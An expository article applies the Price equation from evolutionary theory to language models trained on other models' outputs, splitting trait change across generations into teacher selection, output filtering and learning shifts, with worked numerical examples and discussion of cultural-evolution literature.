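# Biased transmission and the Price equation in AI models trained on other models' outputs

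## The Price equation and training on model outputs

The Price equation is a formula from evolutionary theory for the change in a population's average trait from one generation to the next. It divides that change into selection, which arises because some members leave more descendants than others, and transmission, which arises because descendants differ from their ancestors. George R. Price published the formula in 1970 to describe gene frequencies under natural selection, and later generalised it to evolutionary change of any kind. Because the formula does not refer to genes, researchers have also used it in epidemiology, ecology and the study of human culture. Altenberg applied it in 1995 to genetic algorithms, which are programs that search for a solution by breeding and discarding candidates.

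The Price equation also applies to language models. Developers now commonly train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so one generation learns its behaviour from another. Suppose the new generation refuses dangerous requests more often than the old one did. The developers may have taken most of their training text from the most cautious old models, or they may have drawn on the old models evenly and the new ones came out more cautious than the text they learned from. Comparing the two generations' averages isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but the Price equation can separate them if someone has recorded which model learned from which.

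*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to language models to track traits that change during post-training (the tuning that follows a model's initial training) even though the reward does not target them. Extending the equation across a generation of models also requires specifying what one model passes to another.

### How one model learns from another

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Its weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine those probabilities. Developers first pretrain a base model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and answers questions.

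In distillation, another model supplies the examples. That model is the teacher, the model that learns from it is the student, and the text that a model writes for training is synthetic data. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of how much energy distillation consumes, sets out the common recipe: keep the original prompts, replace the original answers with the teacher's, and fine-tune the student as if the teacher's answers were correct. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the loss

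L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, given everything before it. The loss falls as the student finds the teacher's words more likely. The teacher's weights appear nowhere in the formula.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two models from a recent Japanese project, with 8.6 billion and 32.1 billion weights, each trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens. For fine-tuning, the team collected English and Japanese prompts from about twenty sources. They then had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, write a chain of reasoning and a final answer for most of the prompts, at low, medium and high settings of reasoning effort.

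The outputs then went through three filters. A mechanical check removed those that broke the required format. Next, gpt-oss-120b, now acting as judge, removed examples containing questions about the model itself. It then graded the rest from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and the developers kept only answers that scored 5 on every criterion. Of 50,000 prompts in one mathematics set, 27,040 had an answer that passed all three filters at low effort, and 35,774 did at medium effort. The developers fine-tuned both models on the remaining examples, about 10.8 billion tokens over two passes.

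After that, each student wrote four answers to a prompt, gpt-oss-120b scored them, and training pushed the student towards the best answer and away from the worst. The same teacher therefore shaped LLM-jp-4 both by writing training data and by scoring the students' answers, but only the writing involves copying. The teacher did not write all of the training data. For AnswerCarefully, a set of safety-related instructions, the developers kept the original answers and had the teacher write only the reasoning that leads up to them.

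A teacher can also pass on probabilities instead of text. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a software system for post-training, contrasts conventional distillation with the on-policy kind. In conventional distillation, the student learns from text the teacher wrote, which is often text the student would rarely produce. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, and training penalises each token to which the student gave a higher probability than the teacher did. This alone can shorten a student's responses by more than half, with no reliable change in accuracy, as in one documented run where the developers switched off every other reward and the teacher was a copy of the student's own starting model after five steps of reinforcement learning.

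Large developers combine these methods. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 models generated part of the Nemotron model's pretraining data, including 5.4 million summaries of court cases, and that more than ten specialised teacher models later gave it token-by-token feedback on its own outputs.

### Copying behaviour and copying weights

Liu and colleagues also released the LLM-jp-4 weights for anyone to download. Under the same settings, a copy of the weights gives the same probabilities as the original on every prompt, including prompts nobody has tried. Compressing the weights reduces performance a little. NVIDIA published Nemotron 3 Ultra in 16-bit and 4-bit versions. The 16-bit version scored 56.4 on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and the 4-bit version scored 53.9. Their scores were almost level on several other tests.

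Distillation trains a student model on a finite sample of the teacher's text, or on the teacher's probabilities for some stretch of text, adjusting the student's weights until similar text becomes likely. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each response to any prompt. The training set has no answer from the teacher for almost all possible prompts, so the student's responses to those prompts depend on how it generalises from the answers it did see.

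The result also depends on the student's own base model, because fine-tuning starts from the habits that model acquired in pretraining. LLM-jp-4 could not have inherited its teacher's weights, because its two designs follow Llama 2 and Qwen3 and its developers built its token vocabulary from scratch. *Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a much smaller student of the same teacher, gpt-oss-120b. This student has 370 million weights, and its developers also drew synthetic text from the smaller gpt-oss-20b and two Mistral models.

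A student's base model can already have learned from its teacher's outputs before fine-tuning begins. The LLM-jp-4 developers first put their models through an intermediate stage of training, using an older collection of questions and answers that the teacher, gpt-oss-120b, had rewritten. The models may have picked up some of the teacher's habits at that stage. To estimate how much a student changed what its teacher passed on, researchers have to decide which of these stages to count as teaching.

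### The equation and its derivation

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, states the equation for any two sets of things, "parents" and "offspring", with a record of which offspring came from which parent. Gardner does not discuss AI, but teachers and students fit the scheme. The trait can be any behavioural tendency that one can measure as a number, such as the share of a model's answers that avoid a harmful action. Suppose, to keep things simple, that each student has one teacher. Then for teacher i:

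- zᵢ is the teacher's trait.
- qᵢ is the teacher's share of the teacher generation. With N teachers of equal standing it is 1/N.
- qᵢ′ is the share of the student generation that learned from this teacher.
- wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ is the teacher's relative fitness. A teacher with twice the average share of students has w = 2, and a teacher with none has w = 0. For learned traits the usual name is cultural fitness, which El Mouden, André and colleagues, in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, set out to define through the Price equation.
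- zᵢ′ is the average trait of this teacher's students, and Δzᵢ = zᵢ′ − zᵢ is the difference between them and their teacher.

E stands for an average over teachers that gives each one the weight qᵢ. The covariance Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − E(w)E(z) is positive when teachers with more of the trait have more students, negative when they have fewer, and zero when there is no linear relation. The Price equation is

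change in mean z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The derivation takes a few lines. The shares in each generation add up to 1, so mean fitness is 1:

E(w) = Σ qᵢ (qᵢ′/qᵢ) = Σ qᵢ′ = 1

The students' mean trait is

Σ qᵢ′ zᵢ′ = Σ qᵢ wᵢ (zᵢ + Δzᵢ) = E(wz) + E(w Δz)

Subtracting the teachers' mean, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because E(w) = 1, E(z) equals E(w)E(z), so E(wz) − E(z) is Cov(w, z).

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the change that would have occurred if every student had matched its teacher exactly. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average difference between students and their own teachers, weighted by each teacher's number of students.

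Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, illustrates the selection and transmission terms with three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper picks the best one, which raises average quality from 0.5 to 0.9, so the selection term is 0.4. If the shopper's handling also bruises each apple, lowering its quality by 0.05, the transmission term is −0.05 and the total change is 0.35. Bruising isn't transmission in the ordinary sense, but the term includes all change not due to selection.

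Suppose three teacher models avoid a harmful action in 90%, 60% and 30% of their answers, a mean of 0.60. Six students learn from the most careful teacher, three from the middle one and one from the least careful. The teachers' fitnesses are then 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and the selection term is 0.15. If the students copied their teachers perfectly, their mean would be 0.75. Suppose instead that the three groups of students average 0.80, 0.55 and 0.40. They differ from their teachers by −0.10, −0.05 and +0.10, and weighting these differences by fitness gives a transmission term of −0.065. The students' mean is therefore 0.685. An observer who saw only the overall rise of 0.085 would miss that the choice of teachers raised the mean by 0.15 and that changes during learning lowered it by 0.065.

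The weighting affects how the total is split between selection and transmission, and it is partly a convention. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* derives the equation as a product rule for differences, first changing the shares while the traits stay at their old values, then changing the traits while the shares stay at their new ones. If the order were reversed, the transmission part in the example would be a plain average of −0.017 and the selection part would be 0.102, but the total would still be 0.085. Price's order has the advantage that selection depends only on the teachers' own traits and on how many students each one had.

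Gardner also writes the selection term as the slope of fitness on the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait, so there is no selection if all the teachers behave alike or if there is only one. LLM-jp-4's fine-tuning answers came mostly from gpt-oss-120b. If the members of the population are models, the selection term is zero and the entire difference between teacher and student falls under transmission, including the effect of the three filters. If the members are individual answers, the filters are selection, since an answer with top grades goes on to influence the student and an answer with a single 4 does not. Both descriptions are correct. Mann shows that the transmission term at one level contains a whole Price equation for the level below, with its own selection and transmission terms. An analyst must therefore specify the members of the population before calling anything selection.

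Chance can also produce a covariance. The experiments in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) ran lineages of language models for 12 generations, starting from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. The main model predicted each word from the two before it, and each generation trained on 30,000 tokens built from the previous model's samples. Rare words disappeared when a sample happened to miss them, and fresh text restored lost words, much as migrants bring lost variants back into a population. If words are the members of the population, a missed word has a fitness of zero, even though no filter or preference worked against it. Gardner's remedy is to define w as the expected fitness over all the ways the sampling could have gone, which removes chance from the selection term. With only three or four teachers, one developer's choice can determine which has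 the most students, so the difference between expected and actual fitness is likely to be large.

The Price equation is an identity about a change that has already happened, so forecasting the next generation requires further assumptions about who will learn from whom and how. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that we can interpret the equation's two terms as separate causes only if we assume a model of the causal structure. In the example above, the careful teacher might have had the most students because it was careful, or because it was cheap to run and happened to be careful as well, and the covariance would be 0.15 in both cases. The developers could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning students to teachers in an experiment, or by consulting a record of why they chose each teacher.

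### Why genes allow a shortcut and learning does not

*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) explains why biologists can often leave out the transmission term. Cells replicate DNA faithfully, each of a parent's two copies of a gene has the same chance of being passed on, and mutations occur without regard to whether they would be useful. Offspring do differ from their parents, but outside special cases the differences average out to about zero. If a population of animals becomes steadily more streamlined, selection is therefore the only plausible explanation.

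None of this carries over to culture. A person who learns a song hears a performance, works out what the song is, and later produces their own performance, without physically copying anything in the singer's head. Memory, attention, prior expectations and the learner's purposes all shape the result. These influences tend to push different learners the same way, so their effects don't cancel out. Nettle thinks change through transmission is almost bound to matter more in culture than in genetics.

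Copying a file of weights resembles the genetic case but is more exact. Δz is zero, so a trait can spread only through the number of copies that people make. Distillation resembles the song example, because the student learns from the teacher's outputs without access to its weights. Students that share a base model also start with the same tendencies, which will bias them all in the same direction, whichever teachers they have.

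A proof in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) seems to point the other way. It concerns learners that minimise the expected next-token loss on a body of text. Such a learner recovers the text's next-token probabilities exactly if some setting of its weights can reproduce them, and otherwise ends up with the closest probabilities it can represent. Different architectures trained on the same text should therefore converge on the same behaviour, which would be the teacher's if nothing has filtered or altered the teacher's text. The proof helps show what faithful transmission would require, but real distillation falls well short of it. LLM-jp-4 made two passes over a finite sample, from its own starting point, and its users will send it prompts that resemble nothing in that sample.

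Measurements support this and suggest that faithfulness varies by trait. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compares students trained on identical prompts with answers from different teachers. The typical length of a student's reasoning was close to its teacher's, so Δz was small for that trait. Scores on CL-bench, a test of learning from material in the prompt, did not follow the teachers' ranking. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 but produced the weakest student, at 19.7, while a mid-ranked teacher produced the best, at 22.8. Limited capacity could explain why a student falls short of its teacher, but not why the best teacher's student came last. Kimi-K3 also reached its results with far fewer tokens than the other teachers, and its student matched the length of its reasoning but not its efficiency.

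## Selection and transmission when inheritance is learned

The Price equation is simpler when each student has one teacher, but many models learn from several. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, had more than ten specialised teachers. People also pick up habits from several others, some of whom influence them more than the rest. In 2014, El Mouden, André, Morin and Nettle published a form of the equation that covers this situation. They wrote about human culture, but their version applies to models as easily as Gardner's does.

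### Weighted links and cultural fitness

Each student divides a total influence of 1 among its teachers, and γᵢⱼ is the share of student j's total that belongs to teacher i. Suppose that a student takes three quarters of its training examples from one teacher and a quarter from another. If examples are the measure of influence, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. A teacher's cultural fitness, c, is the sum of its shares over all the students:

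cᵢ = Σⱼ γᵢⱼ

A teacher that supplies a tenth of the data for each of ten students has the same fitness, c = 1, as one that supplies all the data for a single student. El Mouden and colleagues assume two generations of equal size, which makes the average c equal to 1. If there are more students than teachers, dividing every c by the average also makes the average 1.

Δzᵢ is now the average difference between teacher i and the students it influenced, counting each student in proportion to γᵢⱼ. The equation keeps its shape:

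change in mean z = Cov(c, z) + E(c Δz)

For a student with several teachers, the transmission term is based on the difference between the student and the weighted average of its teachers. If the two teachers above score 0.80 and 0.40 on a test of caution, a student that blends them faithfully will score 0.70 and add nothing to the term.

The transmission term then splits again. Since the average of c is 1,

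E(c Δz) = E(Δz) + Cov(c, Δz)

E(Δz) is the constitutive bias, the average change when every teacher counts equally, however many students it has. Cov(c, Δz) is the induced bias. It is positive if the trait tends to increase more in students of more influential teachers, and negative if it tends to increase less. It is zero if all teachers have the same influence or if learning changes the trait by the same amount for every teacher.

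In a hypothetical example, teacher A scores 0.80 on caution and teacher B scores 0.40. One student learns from A and scores 0.76. Three learn from B and score 0.48 each. The teachers' mean is 0.60 and the students' mean is (0.76 + 3 × 0.48)/4 = 0.55, so average caution falls by 0.05.

A has a quarter of the students, which is half of an equal share, so its fitness is 0.5. B's is 1.5. The selection term is

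Cov(c, z) = (0.5 × 0.80 + 1.5 × 0.40)/2 − 0.60 = −0.10

A's student came out 0.04 below its teacher, and B's students came out 0.08 above theirs. That gives

constitutive bias: E(Δz) = (−0.04 + 0.08)/2 = +0.02

induced bias: Cov(c, Δz) = (0.5 × −0.04 + 1.5 × 0.08)/2 − 0.02 = +0.03

The three terms add up to −0.05. Most of the students learned from the less cautious teacher, which on its own would have lowered the mean to 0.50. Changes during learning raised it by 0.05. If A and B had taught two students each, with the same changes, the students would have averaged 0.62, and that rise of 0.02 is the constitutive bias. The remaining 0.03 arose because the students that gained caution outnumbered the others.

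The numbers also fit a simple rule. Suppose that every student ends up 30% of the way from its teacher's score to a common point of about 0.67, perhaps the level that its base model favours. A student of A then loses 0.04 and a student of B gains 0.08. If the fraction is k instead of 30%, the induced bias is exactly −k times the selection term, which here is −0.3 × −0.10 = 0.03. So a shared pull on the students undoes a fixed fraction of the change due to the choice of teachers, whether that change raised or lowered the trait. Two teachers are too few to test the rule, since a straight line fits any two points, but six or seven would allow a real test.

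Reversing Price's order of calculation moves the induced bias from transmission to selection, so reporting all three terms makes it unnecessary to choose an order.

The three-part version also requires a value of Δz for teachers with no students. Such a teacher adds nothing to E(c Δz), but E(Δz) counts it equally with the rest, and there are no students from which to measure its Δz. With people, that value usually can't be recovered, but with models, a researcher can measure it by training a student on the neglected teacher's outputs.

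### One trend, several causes

Nettle uses three simulated song traditions to show how badly a total can mislead. Each has 1,000 singers and runs for 20 generations, and every new singer learns from five singers of the previous generation. The trait is the entropy, or unpredictability, of a singer's style. A high-entropy song is hard to learn because it has many different pitch changes and note lengths and few repeats.

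In one simulation, singers with simpler songs attract more learners, who reproduce what they hear with no average change. The covariance term is negative in every generation and the transmission term stays near zero, so selection explains the fall in entropy. In another, learners choose their teachers at random, but they forget details and replace them with more obvious ones. The covariance term stays near zero, and transmission explains all of the fall in entropy. In the remaining simulation, difficult songs carry prestige, so virtuosos attract the most learners and selection favours high entropy throughout. Entropy still falls, because the learners can't fully reproduce the virtuosos' songs and their simplifications outweigh the effect of selection. The entropy curves from the three simulations look almost identical.

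That last case ought to worry a developer who sees caution decline over several generations of models. The developer may already have been picking more cautious teachers, which would be the natural response to the decline.

Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, reached the same result with a different simulation. Each new individual copied the highest scorer of the previous generation with some set probability, and otherwise copied someone at random. It then changed the copied value by a random amount, which could be biased upwards. Either the preference for high scorers or the upward bias was enough to raise the trait from about 10 to its maximum of 100. Mesoudi applies this result to claims on both sides of the field. One study had attributed the spread of regular past-tense verbs to selection, and another had attributed the spread of portraits whose subjects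 look straight at the viewer to artists' own reworking, but either process could have produced either trend.

The shape of a trend is an unreliable clue to whether selection or transformation caused it. In Mesoudi's simulation, selection produced an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, while transformation produced a steady rise to the maximum. But transformation can also produce an S-shape if individuals differ in how strongly they transform what they learn. Population size is a better clue. Selection worked faster in large populations, which offer more variation to choose from, while transformation went at the same speed in populations of any size. By analogy, if the choice of teachers is driving a trend among models, adding more candidate teachers, and more varied ones, should speed it up.

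A trait that doesn't change is just as hard to interpret. *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory* (Baravalle and Luque, 2022) discusses an experiment in which MacCallum and colleagues bred short loops of computer-generated music. Listeners rated the loops online, the worst-rated loops were dropped, and each new loop combined features of two survivors, with some random changes. The loops' musical appeal rose for 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off, so the selection and transmission terms had become either both zero or equal and opposite. MacCallum and colleagues found that selection had probably not weakened, which leaves opposing changes in transmission as the explanation. Nettle cites the same experiment as a case of selection with no average bias in transmission, which is hard to reconcile with the plateau.

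Separating the causes requires a record of who learned from whom or an experiment that removes one of the terms. Psychologists often use transmission chains (a form of iterated learning), in which each person hears a story and retells it to one other person. Everyone has exactly one descendant, so there is no selection and any change comes from the retelling. Nettle reports that a story can lose most of its resemblance to the original within a few generations, and that the changes run in consistent directions. An equivalent experiment with models would give every teacher the same number of students and the same amount of training data.

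### What "biased transmission" covers

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson (1985) distinguish several kinds of bias in what people copy. Direct bias, now usually called content bias, favours a practice because of its own qualities. Frequency-dependent bias includes conformity. Indirect bias favours people who have some other attractive quality, such as success, and so includes prestige. Together, these are usually called biased transmission. Boyd and Richerson give a separate chapter to guided variation, the changes that learners make to a practice through their own trial and error.

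Users of the Price equation often call its second term "transmission bias". But if the members of the population are individuals, most of what Boyd and Richerson study as biased transmission belongs in the selection term, because a preference for copying some individuals over others changes c. Guided variation changes Δz, so it enters the transmission term. Mesoudi avoids the conflicting terminology by calling the two processes cultural selection and biased transformation.

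Baravalle and Luque suggest that, in doubtful cases, a process belongs to transmission if it alters the content of a practice and to selection if it alters only how common the practice is. They add that the choice is largely conventional, and compare it with meiotic drive, in which one of a parent's two copies of a gene gets into more than half of the eggs or sperm. Meiotic drive is a bias in transmission when the population consists of organisms, but selection when it consists of eggs and sperm. Similarly, the filters on LLM-jp-4's training answers belonged to transmission when the population consisted of models and to selection when it consisted of answers.

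Even with the population fixed, content bias can work through either term of the Price equation. Eriksson and Coultas, whose experiment both Nettle and Mesoudi cite, studied the spread of disgusting stories. Participants preferred the more disgusting stories when they could choose what to read, which is selection, and made stories more disgusting when they passed them on, which is transmission.

The same thing can happen with teachers A and B. Suppose the developers favour caution, so they assign three students to A and one to B, and every student matches its teacher. The students average 0.70, with selection contributing +0.10 and transmission nothing. Now suppose the developers assign two students to each teacher, but the students share a base model that leans towards caution, and each scores 0.10 above its teacher. The average is again 0.70, but selection contributes nothing and transmission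 +0.10. "A content bias towards caution" correctly describes both cases, so the phrase alone doesn't determine whether the change belongs in the selection term or the transmission term.

| Process | Boyd and Richerson's category | What it changes | Term, if the individuals are models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content bias as preference: developers pick teachers for the trait itself | Direct bias | c | Selection |
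| Content bias as reshaping: students alter what they learn | Guided variation is the nearest | Δz | Transmission |
| Prestige bias: developers pick teachers for their success | Indirect bias | c | Selection, if the trait goes with success |
| Conformist bias: the commonest behaviour gains extra influence | Frequency-dependent bias | c | Selection, if the weights follow adoption |

The condition in the last row matters. Suppose five teachers answer the same dangerous request, and three refuse while two comply. A student trains on equal numbers of answers from all five and then refuses every time. If influence means the share of training examples, each teacher has a share of 0.2, a faithful student would refuse 60% of the time, and the extra 40 percentage points fall under transmission. If influence means getting the student to adopt one's behaviour, the three refusing teachers have all of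 it, and the same 40 points fall under selection. If a teacher's influence depends on whether students end up like it, the selection term contains some of what the transmission term ought to measure. Jonathan Birch raised this problem in a comment that Baravalle and Luque report.

The transmission term also includes changes that have nothing to do with learning. Mesoudi warns against equating it with transformation, because a changing environment also affects it. For models, the test is part of that environment. If researchers score the teachers on one set of prompts and the students on a harder set, the students will appear to have lost caution while learning.

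### Who counts as a parent

*Cultural Selection* (Lewens, 2024) turns Birch's worry into a general objection to cultural fitness. A biologist can count an animal's offspring without asking whether they resemble it. Even outside biology, Price kept the number of descendants separate from their resemblance to the original. Musorgsky based ten pieces of music on 11 of the 400 works at an exhibition, and Price suggested measuring a picture's fitness by the number of bars it gave rise to, whether or not the music resembled the picture. Lewens argues that El Mouden and colleagues mix number and resemblance together when they define fitness by influence on a trait.

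Lewens imagines a shy inventor with an excellent gadget that nobody notices, and an outgoing one with a mediocre gadget that everybody sees. People look at the mediocre gadget, decide they can do better, and independently build the excellent one. If these people count as the outgoing inventor's cultural offspring, the Price equation gives strong selection for the mediocre gadget, which no one wanted, offset by a large transmission bias. If they don't count because what they built is so different, then fitness depends on resemblance. Lewens leaves researchers with a choice between using cultural fitness loosely and restricting it to cases where they can count descendants without judging resemblance.

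Distillation looks like one of those cases. Developers can count a teacher's examples or tokens before the student exists, much as Price would have counted bars of music. Weights based on these counts measure exposure, which can be a poor guide to effect. A thousand refusals, for example, may change a student's caution more than a million lines of arithmetic. But the difference between exposure and effect then appears in the transmission term, where researchers can investigate it, instead of being hidden in the definition of fitness.

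Students may also resemble their teachers without having learned from them. In another of Lewens's examples, the followers of celebrity bakers all end up with their idols' techniques. They may have copied every movement from videos, or the talented followers may have admired talented bakers and would have found the good technique anyway. The Price equation gives the same figures in both cases and attributes all of the change to selection. The same problem can arise when students share a base model. If the base model's caution score is 0.67, a teacher that also scores 0.67 will have students that match it exactly, even if they learned nothing from it. Training students from that base model on teachers with quite different scores would show whether the match was a coincidence.

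Nettle, who helped write the cultural version of the equation, later questioned whether most culture has parents and offspring. Inheritance requires that influence run in one direction, and that one can tell which ancestors influenced a descendant and how strongly. Nettle describes two researchers working on a theory. One suggests an idea, and the other drafts a paper. The first reads it and sees that the theory needs revising, and the second changes the next talk accordingly. Each has influenced the other several times, so neither is the ancestor or has a definite cultural fitness. The sounds of a first language may meet these requirements, because children acquire them early, without debate, and then keep them. Moral and political views mostly do not, because people keep revising them in conversation.

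The population could consist of performances of a song instead of singers. Influence would then run in only one direction, because a later performance can't affect an earlier one. But a performance may be influenced slightly by nearly every previous performance in the community, as well as by films, world events and factory noise. Nettle follows the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in concluding that something with too many parents has no parents.

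In an earlier essay, *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017), Nettle separates cultural Darwinism, which treats cultural change as a process of selection, from the broader study of how individual learning adds up across a population. The broader study doesn't require identifiable parents, but the Price equation does, because neither c nor Δz has a value without countable links between parents and offspring.

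A documented distillation run meets Nettle's conditions better than most human learning does. The teacher's weights normally stay fixed while the student trains on its outputs, so the student doesn't influence the teacher. The developers also know where each training example came from. LLM-jp-4's team, for instance, could distinguish the answers that gpt-oss-120b wrote from the original answers they kept. Even moral judgement, a poor candidate for inheritance among people, might qualify in a student model because the influence is one-way. But this argument applies only during the run and only to the sources that the developers recorded.

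The largest gap is the student's base model, which learned from a vast public corpus before the run began. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* describes how later models inherit the effects of selection on such a corpus. Once a filter has shaped which text stays public, a model that only learns to predict that text will acquire the favoured behaviour without repeating the selection. The behaviour may then come from millions of documents, some written by earlier models, perhaps including the teacher, so Godfrey-Smith's objection about too many parents applies in full.

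An experiment in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* suggests that pretrained weights, the unrecorded parent, can have a large effect. It ran OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, for ten generations. Each generation started from the original pretrained weights and trained on text written by the previous generation. Chance losses alone should have left 33% of the rare words in the training text by the end, but 59% survived. The pretrained weights were probably putting rare words back, since simpler word-counting models with no pretraining lost them at almost exactly the predicted rate.

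The gap widens if each generation continues from its predecessor's weights, because the student then inherits through the weights as well as the text. In another experiment from the same paper, OPT-125m learned the home cities of 2,000 fictional people. New, accurate text made up 30% of each generation's training data, and the previous model wrote the rest. When nobody moved, lineages that kept their weights named the right city for 65% of the people, against 19% for lineages that restarted from the pretrained model. When each person had a 40% chance of moving between generations, lineages that kept their weights gave an outdated city for 21% of the people, against 8% for those that restarted. The weights carried both knowledge and error from one generation to the next, so a record of the latest training text would have left out part of the inheritance.

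Human-written text can also be part of the loop. The same paper includes a theoretical model of people who can ask an AI system for a fact instead of finding it out themselves, and who then publish the answer. Text under a human name can therefore have an AI model as its parent, and that model may have learned from the same person's earlier writing. This resembles the back-and-forth between Nettle's two researchers, but it occurs between a population and its models. It undermines the assumption that the human-written part of a training set is independent of the teacher, although it doesn't reverse any link within a single distillation run.

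Where the human text really is independent, the problem is simpler, namely that part of what the student learned has no ancestor among the teachers. Baravalle and Luque discuss the equivalent in human populations, migration. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith add a term to the equation for newcomers without ancestors. Erol Akçay suggested giving each newcomer an imaginary parent with the average trait, so that the newcomer's whole difference from the average would count as transmission. With models, a more direct solution is to score the human answers for caution and treat their source as one more teacher.

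Training that pushes a student away from an example, as LLM-jp-4's last stage did, is harder to fit into the Price equation. Lewens considers a person whose behaviour so shocks others that they do the opposite, and finds no satisfactory value for that person's fitness. A rejected answer raises the same problem, because it changed the student, but giving it a positive weight would treat repulsion as a very inaccurate kind of copying. The algebra allows a negative weight if each student's weights still add up to 1, but a negative number of descendants isn't fitness in any ordinary sense.

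A study of distillation is safest if it starts the record at fine-tuning, gives all the students the same base model and uses only examples that they are meant to imitate. Transmission then includes the base model's contribution and everything else that makes a student differ from its teachers. A control student fine-tuned on data from none of those teachers would give some idea of the size of the base model's contribution.

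## Rejection sampling and output filtering

Developers rarely train a student on everything its teacher writes. In rejection sampling, the teacher generates several outputs for each prompt, and the student trains only on those that pass a test or score best. LLM-jp-4's three filters worked similarly. In the Price equation, they count as selection if we treat outputs as the individuals, and as part of transmission if we treat models as the individuals.

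Outputs can count as individuals even though a piece of text can't reproduce. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018), which applies the Price equation to chemistry, notes that Price kept selection separate from reproduction and allowed for selection among inanimate objects.

The contrast between the two units is clearest when a model trains on its own outputs. Suppose a model repeatedly generates answers, a filter keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on them. Each generation contains only one model, so all change at the level of models is transmission, regardless of the number of rounds or the strictness of the filter. An analyst who looked only at models would correctly report no selection among them, but would miss the filter's selection among answers, which is central to how the training worked.

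### The fitness of an output

Let a(y) be the probability that the filter accepts an output y, and let E[a] be the average of a(y) over everything the teacher writes, which is the overall acceptance rate. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, obtains relative fitness by dividing an individual's fitness by the population's average. If fitness is the chance of acceptance, the relative fitness of an output is

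w(y) = a(y)/E[a]

Teacher B from the earlier example gives cautious answers 40% of the time. Suppose a filter accepts 65% of B's cautious outputs and 40% of the others. The overall acceptance rate is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.50, so a cautious output has a fitness of 1.3 and any other output has a fitness of 0.8. Cautious answers make up 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52 of the kept outputs. The selection differential, which is the average trait of the kept outputs minus the average of all candidates, is 0.12.

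Only the ratio of the acceptance rates matters here. A filter that accepted 6.5% of the cautious outputs and 4% of the others would also raise caution to 0.52, but it would keep only a tenth as many outputs. The share of outputs a filter discards is therefore a poor measure of how strongly it selects for a particular trait.

Best-of-n sampling works differently. The teacher writes n outputs for a prompt, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. Let F(y) be the proportion of the teacher's possible outputs for that prompt that score below y. An output wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, and it could have been any of the n that the teacher wrote. If there are no ties, its fitness is

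w(y) = n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹

With n = 4, an output has a fitness of 4 at the very top and 0.5 at the median. With n = 16, the median output's fitness is about 0.0005.

Best-of-n compares each output only with others from the same teacher, so a teacher whose outputs are all poor still supplies one example per prompt, whereas a fixed standard might reject them all. Best-of-n can also remove much of the difference between teachers in the trait being scored. If the score records whether an answer is cautious, best-of-4 raises teacher A's average from 0.80 to almost 1 and teacher B's from 0.40 to 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87. The gap between their training sets narrows from 0.40 to 0.13.

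### Both levels in one equation

As Mann showed, the transmission term contains a Price equation for the level below. Here each teacher is a group whose members are its outputs. For teacher i, let zᵢ be the average trait of all its candidate outputs, kᵢ the average of the outputs that the developers kept, and zᵢ′ the average of its students. Then

Δzᵢ = (kᵢ − zᵢ) + (zᵢ′ − kᵢ)

The first bracket is the selection differential. Since kᵢ is the fitness-weighted average of the outputs, and their mean fitness is 1, it equals the covariance between fitness and trait among that teacher's outputs, Covᵢ(w, z). The second bracket is the learning shift, ℓᵢ, the difference between the students and the examples they trained on. Putting both into the transmission term gives

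change in mean z = Cov(c, z) + E(c Covᵢ(w, z)) + E(c ℓᵢ)

The three terms are selection between teachers, filtering within teachers, and learning. *The Price equation program* (2018) describes a simpler case, in which members copy themselves exactly and the whole transmission term is selection within groups. Distillation also needs the learning term because students don't copy their examples exactly. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) gives a general version for any sequence of processes, such as filtering followed by learning.

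In the earlier example, one student learned from A and three from B, and average caution fell by 0.05. Suppose the developers used the filter described above on B's outputs and kept all of A's:

| | Teacher A | Teacher B | Contribution to the change in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural fitness, c | 0.5 | 1.5 | |
| Average of all outputs | 0.80 | 0.40 | Between teachers: −0.10 |
| Average of kept outputs | 0.80 | 0.52 | Filtering: +0.09 |
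| Average of students | 0.76 | 0.48 | Learning: −0.04 |

The filtering term is (0.5 × 0 + 1.5 × 0.12)/2 = 0.09. The learning term is −0.04 because every student ended up 0.04 below its training examples, whichever teacher it had. The total is still −0.05.

Learning lowered caution in every student, and B's students gained caution only because of the filter. Without the record of the filter, A's student appeared to lose caution and B's students to gain it, which suggested that a shared base model was pulling them all towards about 0.67. A developer who believed that explanation might remove the filter as unnecessary. If the learning shift stayed at −0.04, B's students would then average 0.36 and the overall mean would be 0.46 instead of 0.55.

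### Filters that are harder to place

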